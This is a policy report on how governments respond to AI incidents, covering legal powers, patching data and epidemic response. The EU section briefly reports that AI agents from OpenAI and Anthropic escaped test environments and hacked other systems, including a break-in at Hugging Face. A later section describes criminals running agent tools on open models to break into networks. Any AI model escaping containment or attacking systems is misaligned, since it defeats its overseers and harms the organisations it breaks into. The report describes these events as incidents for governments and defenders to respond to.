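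| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 5 years 3 months |

The original proposal for the EU AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT appeared 19 months after it. During the negotiations, legislators added these rules, which now matter most for advanced AI. If they had finished within a year, the Commission might have had its powers sooner, but those powers might not have covered general-purpose models.

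The Commission can now demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also lets the Commission start with a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments. Such a dialogue is sensible for a disputed safety rule but would take too long during an attack.

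The first known use of these powers has been slow. In October 2026, The Next Web relayed a Euronews report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, after each had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. An investigation opened in December would start about five months after the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened on 11 July, three weeks before the enforcement powers began.

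That delay doesn't show how fast the Commission would act if a model were doing damage that day. Hugging Face had contained the attack long before, and an investigation has to establish what happened and whether it broke the law. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they're right, the Commission has little power over a model that escapes before its release, even though it has strong power over models on the market.

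### The United States: fast orders and no AI plan

The American order to Anthropic in June 2026 is the fastest known use of a legal power against an advanced model. It helped that the power already existed, that the developer was American, and that it chose to comply at once rather than wait for a court.

Export controls are an awkward emergency tool because Congress wrote them to keep technology out of foreign hands. The June order covered only foreign nationals, so it didn't bar an American criminal from using the models. A company that could identify its users' nationalities could have obeyed the order while leaving the models available to millions of Americans.

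The United States also has a plan for dividing the work in a cyber emergency, set out in a presidential directive of July 2016 and the National Cyber Incident Response Plan that followed in December. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, is responsible for investigating the attacker. The Department of Homeland Security helps victims protect their systems, and the intelligence agencies provide information about the threat. For a significant incident, such as one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, or public health and safety, the agencies form a joint group to coordinate their work.

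The plan saves time in the decision step because agencies don't have to argue about who does what, but it creates no new power to give orders to companies. In December 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a draft update to the plan that separates detection from response and gives private companies a clearer role in both.

A cyberattack by AI agents fits this plan reasonably well. A medical AI system that starts giving dangerous advice in hundreds of hospitals doesn't, and neither does a model that helps someone make a pathogen. No federal plan deals specifically with AI incidents, so officials would have to combine several plans written for other purposes and might disagree about which one applied.

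CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends filling this gap before an incident. A standing group led jointly by the White House's science office and the National Security Council would coordinate the agencies, and contingency plans for particular scenarios would let them act sooner. CNAS also calls for AI companies to help update CISA's incident instructions and for a fixed procedure for learning from each incident. It suggests planning now for compulsory information-sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements fail. Drafting a law in advance can considerably shorten the time it takes to pass, as the Coronavirus Act showed, but it doesn't guarantee that Congress will approve it.

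### China: four phases and an existing chain of command

China can apply a general emergency law to AI without first passing a new law. Its Emergency Response Law dates from 2007, and a revised version took effect on 1 November 2024. The law divides emergency management into four phases. *Prevention* covers planning, supplies and the removal of known risks. *Warning* covers monitoring and public alerts, which for many hazards come in four colours from blue to red. In the *response* phase, officials can close sites, requisition equipment and restrict activities. *Recovery* covers repair, compensation and an inquiry into what went wrong. The severity of an event helps determine which level of government takes charge, so the law settles much of the decision step before an emergency begins.

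For a harmful AI service, prevention might mean testing the model and preparing a way to switch it off. Warning would depend on someone noticing that it was behaving abnormally. Response might include an order to suspend the service, and recovery might include checking the service before it resumed.

AI-specific guidance has come fairly quickly. A group of experts that included the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin called on governments in September 2024 to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. A Chinese standards committee had drafted an emergency guide for generative AI services by that December and issued the final version in September 2025. Nine months from draft to final text is far quicker than the EU's five years, but a technical guide doesn't need the agreement of a parliament and 27 member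 states, and it doesn't have the force of a statute.

A clear chain of command is of little use if local officials don't report bad news. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness. On 20 January, national health officials confirmed that it spread between people, and three days later the authorities closed off the city. The response phase was fast, but officials had already lost weeks in the warning phase. Local officials who fear punishment for an AI incident might delay reporting it in the same way. Chinese courts and newspapers also have less freedom to challenge an emergency order, so the government can act with less delay, but its mistakes are harder to correct.

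### Why a power needs people who can use it

To use any of these laws, someone has to judge whether the evidence meets the trigger, choose an order that will stop the harm, and check that the company has complied. A minister without technical advice may wait too long, or may order far more than is necessary because nobody can suggest a narrower option.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* examines how the US government could get such people in a crisis. It describes seven plausible emergencies for the next two to five years, including AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure, the use of a model to design biological agents, and a failure in a military system that causes an unintended escalation. It then identifies the skills each would require and where people with those skills work. Some federal teams are capable, but they are often small and overstretched,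 and lack the range of skills for a crisis that involves several fields. Most of the expertise is in companies, universities and non-profit organisations.

The study finds that days matter in a crisis, but federal hiring typically takes months. The government's own figures have put the average at around 100 days. If an order takes two days to prepare and serve once the right people are present, but recruiting them takes 100 days, recruitment accounts for 98% of the delay, and shortening the legal procedure to one day would make almost no difference.

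American agencies can in principle bring in people faster by borrowing staff from universities and some other organisations, appointing temporary experts, or using special hiring rules that avoid the normal competition. The institute finds that long hiring times, security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules slow these routes down too. Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because an engineer who understands a company's model well enough to investigate it may own shares in that company or work for its main competitor.

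The institute's main recommendation is a National AI Reserve Corps of experts who already have security clearance and whom the government can call up in a crisis. It also recommends contracts that agencies sign in advance and activate only when needed, faster clearances, and an inventory of the government's existing expertise. These measures let the government do the slow work before a crisis. A reserve also needs practice, because experts in neural networks may never have written a legal order, and lawyers with that experience may not know what a model's weights are.

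The study covers only the United States, which has more AI experts than almost any other country. A government with five suitable specialists has less to organise, but its response suffers more if two of them are abroad or have left for better-paid jobs, even if its laws give it powers as strong as any other government's.

### The case against broad emergency powers

A government that can use a power quickly can also misuse it quickly. It could call an embarrassing chatbot a security threat shortly before an election, or shut down an AI service that journalists and opposition parties rely on. By the time a court ruled the order unlawful, the election would be over.

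Secrecy makes such abuse harder to detect. Under the British proposals that Martin describes, ministers who issued an order would have to publish a notice naming the company that received it. They wouldn't have to name the supplier or send it a copy of the order, and they could forbid the recipient from discussing it. Ministers have a reasonable case for keeping some details secret, because a public order might show attackers where a weakness is. But a supplier that doesn't know about an order can't challenge it or correct factual errors in it.

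Smith, in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects to both the breadth and the timing of an October amendment to the cyber bill. The amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that don't cooperate. A developer could count as a critical supplier, and so be covered, because an energy company or data centre used its model. The government introduced the clause late in the bill's passage, leaving Parliament little time to examine it. These procedural objections are serious even if the power is necessary. A government that has had more than two years to prepare a bill can't easily claim that its most far-reaching part is urgent.

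Honest officials can also be wrong, because early evidence in an AI incident is often incomplete. Their errors harm people who have done nothing wrong, such as hospital staff who lose a tool they depend on. Anthropic regarded the June order as an error of this kind.

Companies may also give in to pressure without any order. If a minister can shut down a developer's most profitable product overnight, a quiet request to change how the product answers political questions is an implied threat. This may be the hardest abuse to prevent, because the minister never formally uses the power and a court would have no document to review.

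Finally, companies can keep their products away from countries with demanding rules. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Defenders then lose access to the best tools for finding flaws in their own software, which also worries Reynolds. The figures only modestly support this concern. Britain had no general AI law, so its 7% must come from other rules or from commercial decisions. The EU's figure is four percentage points higher, but some of that difference may have nothing to do with the AI Act. Neither figure measures the effect of an emergency power that a government might use once in ten years. Such a power would probably deter companies less than a duty that applies to every release.

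### Safeguards that keep the speed

Several safeguards reduce these dangers, and some, such as those in the Civil Contingencies Act, cause little delay. Under the Act, ministers may make emergency regulations only if the need is urgent and existing laws might not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Courts can strike down regulations that violate human rights. The parliamentary vote, the time limits and court review all apply after the regulations take effect, so they don't delay the first response.

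An early expiry date also makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. Consider an order that costs legitimate users an amount *c* a day for *D* days, and that prevents a loss *B* if the threat is real. If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, the order does more good than harm when:

*p × B > c × D*, or equivalently *p > cD/B*

If an order costs $20 million a day and could prevent a $1 billion loss, a two-day order is worthwhile when the threat has more than a 4% chance of being real, and a 30-day order when the chance is more than 60%. Officials could therefore impose a short order on the first credible warning and extend it only if the evidence gets stronger. The calculation assumes that two days are enough to prevent the loss, for instance because the developer can repair the safeguard in that time. If they aren't, the short order is less useful, but it still gives investigators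 two days to find out whether the alarm was false.

Expiry dates are a weak protection if the same official can keep renewing the order. American presidents have extended the national emergency over Iran every year since it was declared in 1979. Requiring a court or the legislature to approve each renewal would help, especially if the standard of proof rose each time.

Emergency powers are less open to abuse and error when they apply in few cases. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes rules that would cover only the most capable general-purpose models. After a developer reported an incident, a government agency would coordinate emergency containment, if necessary, before investigating the cause. The agency would have the authority to get extensive access to the model for that investigation. But a less capable model can still do serious damage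 if a country has connected it to its power grid, and a law restricted to frontier models wouldn't cover it.

Other safeguards address particular objections. Compensating users who lose a service because of a mistaken order would give officials a reason to be careful. An independent reviewer with security clearance could examine secret orders. Requiring officials to record informal requests to companies would make pressure easier to uncover, if they complied. Exempting hospitals and other essential users would reduce the harm from a shutdown, but each exemption leaves the model running somewhere, and deciding who is exempt takes time the government may not have.

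Agreement between countries could ease the fear of losing access, since a developer has less reason to avoid one country if its neighbours have the same rules. It could also help countries that have no authority over any leading developer. Treaties are slow to negotiate, but Chatham House notes that governments can draft crisis arrangements in calm periods and leave disputes over enforcement and sovereignty for later. International bodies can also activate their own procedures without waiting for every state to agree. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, already has crisis arrangements that it could extend to a market shock caused by AI. Such a procedure can put a Kenyan regulator in touch with an American one within hours, though the American regulator would still have to decide whether to issue the order.

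## Repairing software before it is attacked

Cyberattacks provide the best data for comparing the speed of harm with the speed of response, because security companies have recorded for years when software makers fixed a flaw and when attackers first used it. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an attacker break in, and a *patch* is an update that removes it. To *exploit* a vulnerability is to use it in an attack. Defenders are in time if they install the patch on a machine before an attacker reaches it.

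### From a flaw to a fix

A vulnerability goes through six stages before it stops being dangerous.

| Stage | Who is responsible | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | The software's maker, an outside researcher or an attacker | Very little, now that AI models can search code |
| Verifying it | The finder or a security firm | Someone has to reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is |
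| Reporting it | The finder, who tells the maker privately | The maker may be a volunteer with a full inbox |
| Writing a patch | The maker | The patch must not break anything else |
| Releasing it | The maker | Large companies often release patches on a fixed schedule |
| Installing it everywhere | Every organisation that uses the software | Testing, downtime and old equipment |

Nobody controls the whole process. An AI developer can greatly speed up the first stage but has no say in when a hospital restarts its computers.

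By convention, whoever finds a software flaw publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if the maker finishes early. The delay gives users time to update. The deadline also puts pressure on the maker to write a patch, since the flaw will become public with or without one.

Once a patch is released, users need to install it before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, and AI makes this quicker, as the Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues showed. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is then in more danger than before its release.

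Installing a patch immediately has its own risks. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports around the world in 2024. Administrators therefore test a patch before they install it, and a hospital also has to find a time when it can do without the machine being patched.

### Project Glasswing's first results

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which tests whether a head start helps defenders protect software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical by 22 May. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions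 earlier with an older Anthropic model.

Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. Anyone can read and reuse open-source code, much of the internet depends on it, and its maintainers are often volunteers. Far fewer of the flaws the model found in these projects had reached the later stages.

| Open-source flaws, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
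| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some that Anthropic passed on without a human check, at the maintainers' request. Such checks are generally hard to skip because nearly four in ten of the flaws that people examined were less serious than the model had estimated or not real, and maintainers were already flooded with poor bug reports written by AI.

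Anthropic gives three reasons why only 14% of the reported flaws were counted as patched. Most of the reports were recent, so the 90 days hadn't run out. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, which makes the count too low. And the system for repairing open-source software was overloaded before the new reports arrived.

The first reason was temporary. Even for a flaw discovered on 22 May, the 90 days ended on 20 August, so the number of patches is presumably much higher by now. The overload is more worrying, because the backlog grows as long as reports arrive faster than maintainers can handle them. Suppose a project receives ten serious reports a week and can fix two. After ten weeks it has 80 unfixed flaws, and if it fixes them in order, the last one will wait another 40 weeks, more than three times the 90 days. A model that finds flaws faster makes the wait longer.

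Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. If a project can fix only two flaws a week, slower reporting leaves the same number unfixed and saves the maintainers from sorting through reports they have no time to act on. The delay does little harm if the most serious flaws are sent first, but an attacker with a similar model could find one of the flaws that Anthropic is holding back.

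Anthropic says that a serious bug found by the model takes two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because an average taken a few weeks into a project can include only bugs that are already patched, and it leaves out the slowest cases, which are still open.

Early access protected software most readily where the organisation that found a flaw also owned the code and employed people to fix it, as Mozilla did. Anthropic's business customers also patched their own code, fixing over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 75, because it isn't limited to serious flaws. Anthropic also sells these models, and it didn't say how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had been fixed. Ee and Kraprayoon note that restricted access makes developers' claims hard to check. Still, the contrast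 fits the view that staff and ownership of the code mattered more than the ability to find flaws.

None of these figures measures how many users have installed the fixes. One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, and would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. Device makers still have to put the corrected library into their products, and owners have to install the update. Meanwhile, comparable models had become available to the public by September.

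### What a negative time to exploit means

Mandiant tracks the *time to exploit*, the number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the flaw. In the company's announcement of its latest annual report, Kutscher gives an estimated average of minus seven days for 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives averages of 63 days for 2018 and minus one for 2024.

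A negative number means that the first attack came before the patch. Security specialists call such a flaw a *zero-day*, because the maker has had no days to fix it. A flaw that attackers first exploit after the patch is an *n-day*. The average combines both kinds. Take three flaws that attackers first exploited 40 days before the patch, 10 days before it and 29 days after it:

*(−40 − 10 + 29) / 3 = −7*

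The average is minus seven, although users had four weeks to protect themselves against the third flaw.

Mandiant's average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, so it excludes the hundreds that Mozilla fixed before anyone attacked them. Exploited flaws are a small minority. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* puts them at 0.8% of the flaws disclosed in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. Rapid7 sells security products, but the true share would have to be many times larger for exploited flaws to be more than a small minority.

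Better defence can even push the average down. If everyone in the example installed the third patch within a week, attackers would have no reason to exploit that flaw. Only the two zero-days would remain in the data, and the average would fall from minus 7 to minus 25 even though the world had become safer. Better detection of zero-days also lowers the average, because more of them get into the data.

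The fall since 2018 is also weak evidence about AI. Most of it happened before models could find serious flaws on their own, and Mandiant doesn't regard the breaches of 2025 as the direct result of AI. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The number should have jumped in 2025 if AI had given attackers a large supply of new flaws that year.

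Patching a flaw is still useful after attacks have begun, because the first attackers are usually few and others follow once the flaw is public. One of the three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025, all of them zero-days, was in Microsoft's SharePoint software. At least two groups used it before the patch and three more did so afterwards. Schneier (2024), in *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, quotes a finding by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure.

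Suppose attackers begin to exploit a flaw seven days before a patch is released, and a hospital installs the patch 40 days after its release. The hospital is exposed for 47 days. If it installed the patch five days after release, it would be exposed for 12 days, about a quarter as long, even though the attacks would still have begun before the flaw was fixed.

Older data show how much installing updates quickly can help. Mandiant studied 138 flaws exploited in 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Of these, 97 were zero-days, which attackers exploited before a patch was available, and 41 were n-days, which they first exploited after a patch was released. Attackers exploited 29% of the n-days within a week and 56% within a month, CPO Magazine reports. An organisation that always updated within a week would therefore have patched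 about seven in ten of the n-days before the first attack. Faster updating could not have prevented the first attacks on the zero-days, because there was no patch to install.

To defend against zero-days, organisations need measures that work without a patch. They can take machines off the public internet, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep logs to detect intruders. Anthropic recommends such measures because they don't depend on any single patch arriving in time.

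### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

In September 2026, the expected surge in AI-assisted attacks had not yet happened. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. By November, the situation had changed.

On 24 November the NCSC, the UK's cybersecurity agency, reported "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers use software that security testers built to let AI agents probe a network. They run it on cheap open models or on model access bought from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used the most common tool, Artex, to break into the European Commission's systems in October. The agents work faster and search more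 thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run in large numbers. They also generate a lot of visible activity, so an organisation that monitors its network can detect them easily.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate had risen about eightfold. Many of the breaches may have involved AI, but the regulator's count includes all unauthorised access, and a single break-in at a company that serves many others can produce many reports.

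The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex. On 5 December it added that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

These sources agree on the direction of the trend, but they don't provide numbers that can be added together. The British and American warnings include no totals, and the Japanese figure doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and the timing suggests that open-weight models played a part, but timing alone is weak evidence of a cause.

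The rise in attacks also strained the people who help victims. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, reports that some firms no longer have the capacity to take on everyone who asks, though others disagree that there is a shortage. If there is one, countries respond more slowly just when attacks become more frequent, because many victims need the same few specialists at once.

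### Capability and capacity as causes

The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks was new, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A typical weakness was a forgotten access key. Such a key might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI agent can find it in minutes.

Attacks rose in the autumn because AI had made it easy for attackers to search for the forgotten keys. The keys were already there in the spring, so poor security alone doesn't explain the timing. Differences in the capacity to respond explain why only some organisations suffered. The following invented figures show how AI capability and the capacity to respond combine, for 1,000 organisations of each kind.

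| Break-ins a year | Before cheap AI agents | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weak security | 20 | 100 |
| Good security | 1 | 5 |

AI agents multiply break-ins by five in both groups, adding 80 among the organisations with weak security and only 4 among those with good security. Either keeping the agents unavailable or giving the first group good security would, on its own, have prevented at least 76 of the 80, so there is no sensible way to say what share of those 76 AI caused.

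Nobody can recall the open models that attackers already have. For attacks of this kind, at least, the remaining option is to improve security.

The NCSC's judgement is limited as evidence because the agency can describe only the attacks it knows about, and it is least likely to know about those by quiet, skilful intruders. Google has identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI, which good practice in updating software could not have stopped. Capabilities are also still improving, so good practice may prevent a smaller share of next year's attacks. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations to reconsider their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute,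 a test that contained no deliberately planted flaw.

The victim of a preventable attack may not have been able to afford to prevent it. A bank with a large security team and a clinic with one part-time technician may have the same forgotten key, but only the bank employs someone to look for it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, which is a criticism of underinvestment as much as carelessness.

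### Getting protection to hospitals and utilities

Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gains time but doesn't cure anyone. Glasswing's first partners were among the most advanced organizations in the software industry. Hospitals, water utilities and port authorities, by contrast, run essential services on old equipment, spend too little on security and lose skilled staff to banks that pay more. They managed because human attackers were scarce and usually chose other targets. Cheap AI agents remove that protection because an attacker can now target a small hospital as well as a bank.

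Markets may not solve this. Hospitals and utilities are a small and fragmented group of customers, so security companies have little reason to build products for them, and AI developers don't know how a water plant works. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to organise the work, along the lines of the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. It would have three parts:

1. *Triage* decides who gets help first. Energy, water, transport and communications come before shopping centres, and so do companies through which help can reach many others, such as cloud providers.
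2. *Translation* turns a model into a tool that a hospital can safely use. Engineers would first test it on a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the hospital's systems, where a mistake harms no patients.
3. *Distribution* sends engineers to install the tools and work alongside the staff, because a hospital that can't hire a security specialist can't supervise an AI tool either.

ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, is investing more than $40 million in tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. Distribution could cost a similar amount every year. If a country has 1,000 hospitals, and each engineer can look after five of them and costs $200,000 a year, the total is $40 million a year, excluding the cost of replacing old machines.

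The argument is incomplete because a head start can help even a hospital that has never heard of Glasswing. If the hospital's staff use Firefox and their browsers update automatically, they get Mozilla's 271 fixes without doing anything. A cloud provider that patches its own servers protects every customer at once. Restricted access therefore provides more than extra time where updates arrive automatically, but it does very little for a scanner or a water pump that someone has to patch by hand.

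The NCSC's autumn findings also raise doubt about the remedy. If attackers mostly get in through forgotten keys and missing updates, many hospitals may gain more from another technician and new computers than from an advanced AI tool. Ee and Kraprayoon list staff and money among the things that must come with the tools, but most of their plan is about the tools.

More patches also mean more work for the people who install them. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that in the spring the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". It advised them to start with internet-connected machines, automate updates where possible, and consider giving up old technology that they can't secure. By December, the NCSC wanted patches installed within hours, according to KBY Technologies. A hospital that tests every update by hand can't do that. It could install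 an update on a few unimportant machines first, then on the rest the same day if nothing breaks, but staff would still have to be on duty when the update arrives.

### Whether AI will favour defenders in the long run

Anthropic expects the danger to be temporary. Once developers routinely use capable models to check their code, they can remove most flaws before release, and attackers will have much less to find. Defenders have an advantage because developers can search a program before any attacker has seen it, and fixing a flaw once removes it for every attacker.

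Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's NCSC, instead expects AI to help attackers more at first, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Lohn lists the need for reliability as one of the lasting disadvantages of defence. An attacker's agent can fail repeatedly and keep trying, but a hospital may not trust a defensive agent for years after it wrongly shuts down a ward's computers once.

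The two views are compatible, since they concern different periods. Optimists and pessimists disagree about how long the first period lasts and who gets to leave it. Suppose a program contains 500 serious flaws, its developers fix 30 a month, and new code adds 10 a month. The flaws are gone after 25 months. If AI raises the number of fixes to 110 a month, they are gone after five. But if AI also lets the developers write code so fast that new code adds 100 flaws a month, clearing them takes 50 months, twice as long as without AI.

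This calculation applies only to software that somebody still maintains. Much hospital and industrial equipment runs on programs whose makers have stopped issuing updates. Better models make the flaws in these programs easier to find, but the makers no longer fix them. Owners of this equipment will not benefit from the long-run advantage AI gives defenders until they can afford to replace it.

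## Public-health capacity and biological harm

An AI model can make it more likely that someone causes an outbreak, but it has much less influence on how many people then fall ill, which depends mainly on the pathogen and the country it reaches. A good health system limits an outbreak whatever its cause.

Epidemiologists measure how readily a disease spreads by its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows while *R* is above 1 and shrinks once it falls below 1. Laboratories and surveillance, the routine collection of signs of disease, allow efforts to lower *R* to start sooner. Contact tracers look for people a patient may have infected, so that these people can isolate before they infect others. Protective equipment keeps nurses from catching the disease and passing it on, and vaccines protect people before they are exposed. Hospitals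 mostly save people who are already ill, though a badly equipped one can spread the infection. All these measures depend on public trust, because people who fear the authorities hide their symptoms and don't name their contacts.

### What a delay costs

Suppose an outbreak starts with one case and cases double every four days. After *t* days:

*cases = 2^(t/4)*

If an outbreak starts with one case and doubles every four days, a country that finds it on day 20 has 32 cases to deal with, while one that finds it on day 48 has 4,096. The 28-day delay allows seven more doublings, so the slower country starts its response with 128 times as many cases. A four-day doubling time is plausible, since Covid-19 cases doubled about every three days in much of Europe in early March 2020.

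The same delay costs far less when a disease spreads slowly.

| Cases double every | Growth by day 20 | Growth by day 48 | Effect of the 28-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 32-fold | 4,096-fold | 128 times as many cases |
| 8 days | 6-fold | 64-fold | 11 times as many |
| 24 days | 1.8-fold | 4-fold | 2.2 times as many |

Slowing the spread can help as much as finding the outbreak sooner. Bengio and colleagues list reducing indoor transmission among the ways to lower biological risk, and better ventilation works even before anyone knows there is an outbreak. If ventilation lengthened the doubling time from four days to eight, an outbreak that began with one case and went unnoticed until day 48 would have grown to 64 cases instead of 4,096.

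Constant doubling is a fair model for only part of an outbreak. While there are few cases, chance matters more than the average, so the disease may die out, or one person at a crowded event may infect dozens. Later, growth slows as people change their behaviour, the authorities act, or fewer people are left to infect. If *R* starts at 2, cases stop growing once about half the population is immune. In a city of a million, 4,096 cases are only 0.4% of the population, so immunity hardly matters yet, but by day 80 the formula gives more cases than the city has people. The model never applies to a disease that doesn't pass from person to person, where the toll depends on how many people the release reaches and how soon they get treatment.

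### Ebola in Nigeria and Liberia

In 2014 the same Ebola virus reached countries with very different institutions. On 20 July, an infected airline passenger from Liberia landed in Lagos, a Nigerian city of 21 million people. Nigeria had 20 cases and eight deaths, according to *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* (Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues, 2014). *The link between the West African Ebola outbreak and health systems* reports 10,675 cases in Liberia, more than 500 times as many as in Nigeria, although Liberia had about a fortieth of the population. *Mortality, Morbidity and Health-Seeking Behaviour during the Ebola Epidemic 2014–2015 in Monrovia* puts Liberia's deaths at over 4,800 and adds that the true number of cases may have been three times the official count, partly because full treatment units turned patients away without counting them.

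Doctors at a private hospital in Lagos first treated the passenger for malaria. When he didn't improve, they suspected Ebola because of where he had come from, isolated him and had a local university laboratory test his blood. On 23 July, three days after he landed, the authorities opened an emergency centre.

They could do this quickly because Nigeria already had such a centre for polio, set up in October 2012 according to *The role of polio emergency operations centers*. The polio centre's deputy manager took charge of the Ebola response and brought several of its staff, who were used to daily targets and a single chain of command. More than 150 contact tracers worked in Lagos. Across the country, tracers made about 18,500 visits to check 894 contacts for symptoms. *Ebola in West Africa* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent experts within 72 hours and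 that Nigeria had an Ebola treatment unit in 14 days. The virus passed through only three generations of patients, and the country was free of Ebola by 20 October, according to *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola* (Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016).

Nigeria's figures also show why tracing has to start early. Its teams followed about 45 contacts for each case. At that rate, teams would have to follow about 1,400 contacts for the 32 cases in the earlier example, and about 183,000 for the 4,096 cases.

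Liberia had 50 doctors for 4.3 million people before the epidemic, Fall (2019) writes in *Ebola virus disease outbreak in Liberia*. *An account of the Ebola virus disease outbreak in Nigeria* contrasts the quick diagnosis in Lagos with the several weeks it took to diagnose the disease in Liberia, Guinea and Sierra Leone. By mid-August 2014 Liberia needed 1,000 isolation beds and had few of them. Taxi drivers carried sick people around the capital looking for a bed, according to *Distribution of household disinfection kits during the 2014-2015 Ebola virus outbreak*. Liberia coordinated its response through the same kind of management system as Nigeria, yet it had 6,525 cases by 2 November, Nyenswah, Fahnbulleh and colleagues (2014) report in *Ebola Epidemic*. A good management system evidently can't make up for a shortage of beds and staff, or for a late start.

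Nigeria also had several advantages that had little to do with its capacity:

- The virus entered Nigeria once, by air. Liberia borders Guinea, where the epidemic began, and people carried the virus across the region by land. *Epidemiological and Surveillance Response to Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak in Lofa County* names this movement, which brought the disease to several large cities at once, as a main reason for the epidemic's size.
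- Nigeria had four months' warning. By July its doctors knew that Ebola was in the region, whereas the first doctors to see it in Guinea had no reason to expect it.
- The passenger was already so ill when he landed that he went straight to hospital. If his symptoms had started a few days later, he might have fallen ill among people who didn't know where he had been.

Nigeria was also lucky later, when an infected person flew to the city of Port Harcourt while ill and started a second cluster that stayed small.

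Nigeria's system wasn't especially strong either. Money reached the emergency centre late, and an isolation ward opened late because few health workers were willing to staff it. Early press reports scared some people into drinking large amounts of salt water to protect themselves. Shuaib and colleagues credit the emergency centre with much of the success, though several of them worked for the organisations that ran the response. The comparison is good evidence for the value of early diagnosis and a practised team, but with only two countries, we can't tell how much of the 500-fold gap these explain.

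Ebola also gives responders more time than many diseases do. People pass it on mainly once they are visibly ill, and World Health Organization researchers estimated in September 2014 that cases in Liberia were doubling about every 24 days. If Nigeria had faced a disease whose cases doubled every four days, its three-day start would have been just as valuable, but the outbreak would have grown far more during the 14-day wait for a treatment unit.

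### Finding an outbreak sooner

Health agencies can test sewage for pathogens, including those shed by people who never see a doctor. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and the health service offered boosters to children under ten before anyone had been paralysed. The CDC began a national wastewater programme in 2020, and by 2025 it had well over 1,000 monitoring sites covering roughly 40% of Americans. Coverage is much lower in most poorer countries.

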